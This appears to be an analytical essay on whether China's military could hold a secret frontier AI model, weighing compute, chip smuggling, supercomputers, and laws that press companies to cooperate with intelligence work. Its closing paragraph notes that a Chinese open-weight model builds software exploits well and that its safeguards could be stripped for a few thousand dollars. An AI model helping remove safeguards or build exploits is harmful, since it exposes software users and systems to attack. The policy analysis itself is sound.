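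The largest contract WireScreen documented was a $55 million (approximate) deal for a cluster of 474 computers at the National University of Defense Technology. If each computer held eight H100s, the cluster would have 3,792 chips and would take about 33 years to complete the example frontier run. But the price was about $116,000 per computer, well below what eight H100s would have cost, so the real cluster is probably slower.

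The PLA's known computers might still be enough to train a model that was good by the standards of a few years ago. DeepSeek trained V3 in about two months on 2,048 H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly. A cluster of 3,792 H800s could have trained it in about a month. The PLA's known computers therefore don't rule out a secret military model as good as the best Chinese models of late 2024, if the PLA had people who could match DeepSeek's methods.

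The military also has a long history of building supercomputers. The National University of Defense Technology built Tianhe-1A, the world's fastest in late 2010, and Tianhe-2, which held the title from 2013 to 2015. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which outside researchers have linked to PLA signals intelligence, helped develop the Sunway line, whose TaihuLight was the fastest from 2016 to 2018. Around 2021 China put two faster machines into service without entering either in the TOP500 ranking. Foreign specialists learned about them mainly from scientific papers and private contacts.

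China did hide the full extent of its computing power in this case, but the machines are poorly suited to AI. In 2022 Chinese researchers reported that they had used one of them, a Sunway with more than 37 million processor cores, to train a very large language model at about 10¹⁸ calculations a second. The 250,000 H100s in the example run would do about 10²⁰, so the Sunway machine would need around 50 years to complete that run. The Jiangnan institute is also among the buyers listed in WireScreen's report, so its own processors evidently don't meet all its needs.

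### Whether the PLA could outdo Chinese companies

A secret frontier training run would be harder to fit into China's supply of chips than into America's. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese customers owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, equivalent to about a million H100s. The example run would have used a quarter of that for six months. Alibaba, ByteDance and the other companies would have had to give up much of their capacity, and their engineers would have known.

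Smuggling could make China's supply of AI chips larger than it appears. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 paper from an American think tank, gives a middle estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Investigators have traced only a small part of this trade. C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, identified 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million, which would be perhaps 450 chips at $30,000 each, and thinks the true number is much higher. The legal supply may also have grown, because the Trump administration began allowing licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 in December 2025.

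The PLA could in principle have gathered 100,000 smuggled chips in one place, but it would have had to outbid companies that badly wanted them. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which they used remotely, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). They would have had less reason to do that if chips had been plentiful in China. The PLA could also rent computers abroad through a front company, but it would have to keep its work secret in foreign data centers that American intelligence has good reason to watch.

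The PLA could beat the Chinese companies without reaching the American frontier. In testimony to Congress, Mahmood (2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The PLA might need fewer chips than in the example run, and it can order its own officers to work on a project. But it would still need a better team than those at DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and have to keep buying chips as those companies improved.

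McFaul and Bresnick write that, "to our knowledge", companies, not the government, are developing China's most capable models. They have read thousands of PLA procurement documents, though all were public. The Pentagon's annual report to Congress on the Chinese military, published in December 2025, credited China's commercial and academic AI sectors with narrowing the gap with American language models. The Pentagon has a strong interest in warning Congress about the PLA and can draw on secret intelligence, so it would probably have wanted to mention a military model that led the field, though it might have left one out to protect a source.

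The PLA is therefore unlikely to have a secret model better than those of the Chinese companies, and even less likely to have one better than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. The stronger argument for hidden capability in China holds even if the PLA trains no models itself.

### What companies may have to hand over

A Chinese company could let the military use an internal model that nobody else has seen, and Chinese law would help keep this secret. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work, and to protect any secrets they learn from it. A separate defense mobilization law lets the state requisition civilian resources in an emergency.

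Lawyers disagree about how much the intelligence law compels, because it refers to cooperation "in accordance with law" without spelling out the limits. The government also has many other ways to put pressure on a company. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and told the volunteers who maintained it. The following month China's industry ministry suspended an information-sharing partnership with the division for six months because the division had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw. Alibaba now makes Qwen, which can help look for such flaws.

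Chinese rules in force since September 2021 require makers of network products to report security flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. That ministry shares the reports with the Ministry of State Security, according to a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Chinese spies may therefore benefit from security flaws that a company's AI discovers, even without access to the model.

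Officials can also reward cooperation. A joint report by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House's committee on China describes Chinese AI developers that lose a lot of money and depend on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with President Xi Jinping in February 2025. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the committee on China used corporate filings to argue that DeepSeek had "significant" ties to government interests, including state-connected hardware distributors and a research institute, Zhejiang Lab.

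Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, sued the US government and won in one court. Zhipu and DeepSeek seem very unlikely to challenge the PLA in that way.

The best evidence of a direct relationship concerns Zhipu. The House committees reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees believe the bureau handles signals intelligence and cyber espionage, which would make it one of China's closest equivalents to the NSA. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and Zhipu.

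The public report does not describe the visitors' discussions. They may have been getting early access to a model, buying an ordinary product or asking for technical support. The Republicans who led the investigation want to keep Chinese models out of government work, so they had reason to stress military ties. But Anthropic engineers have reportedly worked inside the NSA, so a similar arrangement between Zhipu and the PLA would not be surprising.

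A State Department spokesperson told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. This accusation is vague. It could mean that DeepSeek gave special help, or only that it knows the PLA uses its models.

The tenders are some evidence against widespread special access. Units were still asking for publicly available models in May 2026, and some wanted them for office work that a company's internal model could also have done. As with the Pentagon, though, a secret arrangement for one cyber unit would not show up in other units' purchases.

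Competition for users at home and abroad also gives Chinese companies a reason not to hold back a good model for long. But according to the House report, the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. That would make it much harder for outsiders to judge what the PLA might be getting.

Access to Chinese companies' unreleased models would probably put the PLA only a little ahead of the Chinese public. If a company's internal model were four months ahead of its released one, and Chinese releases trailed American ones by the usual seven months, the PLA would still be about three months behind the American public and further behind the American companies' own staff.

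The gap may matter less in hacking. The House Committee on Homeland Security cites an American developer's finding, in September 2026, that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. The committee concludes that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in such areas. Five months is close to six, and American companies had better models by then. But the PLA can now download a model that Anthropic's rivals and the NSA would have wanted in the spring, and removing its safeguards would cost only a few thousand dollars in computing.
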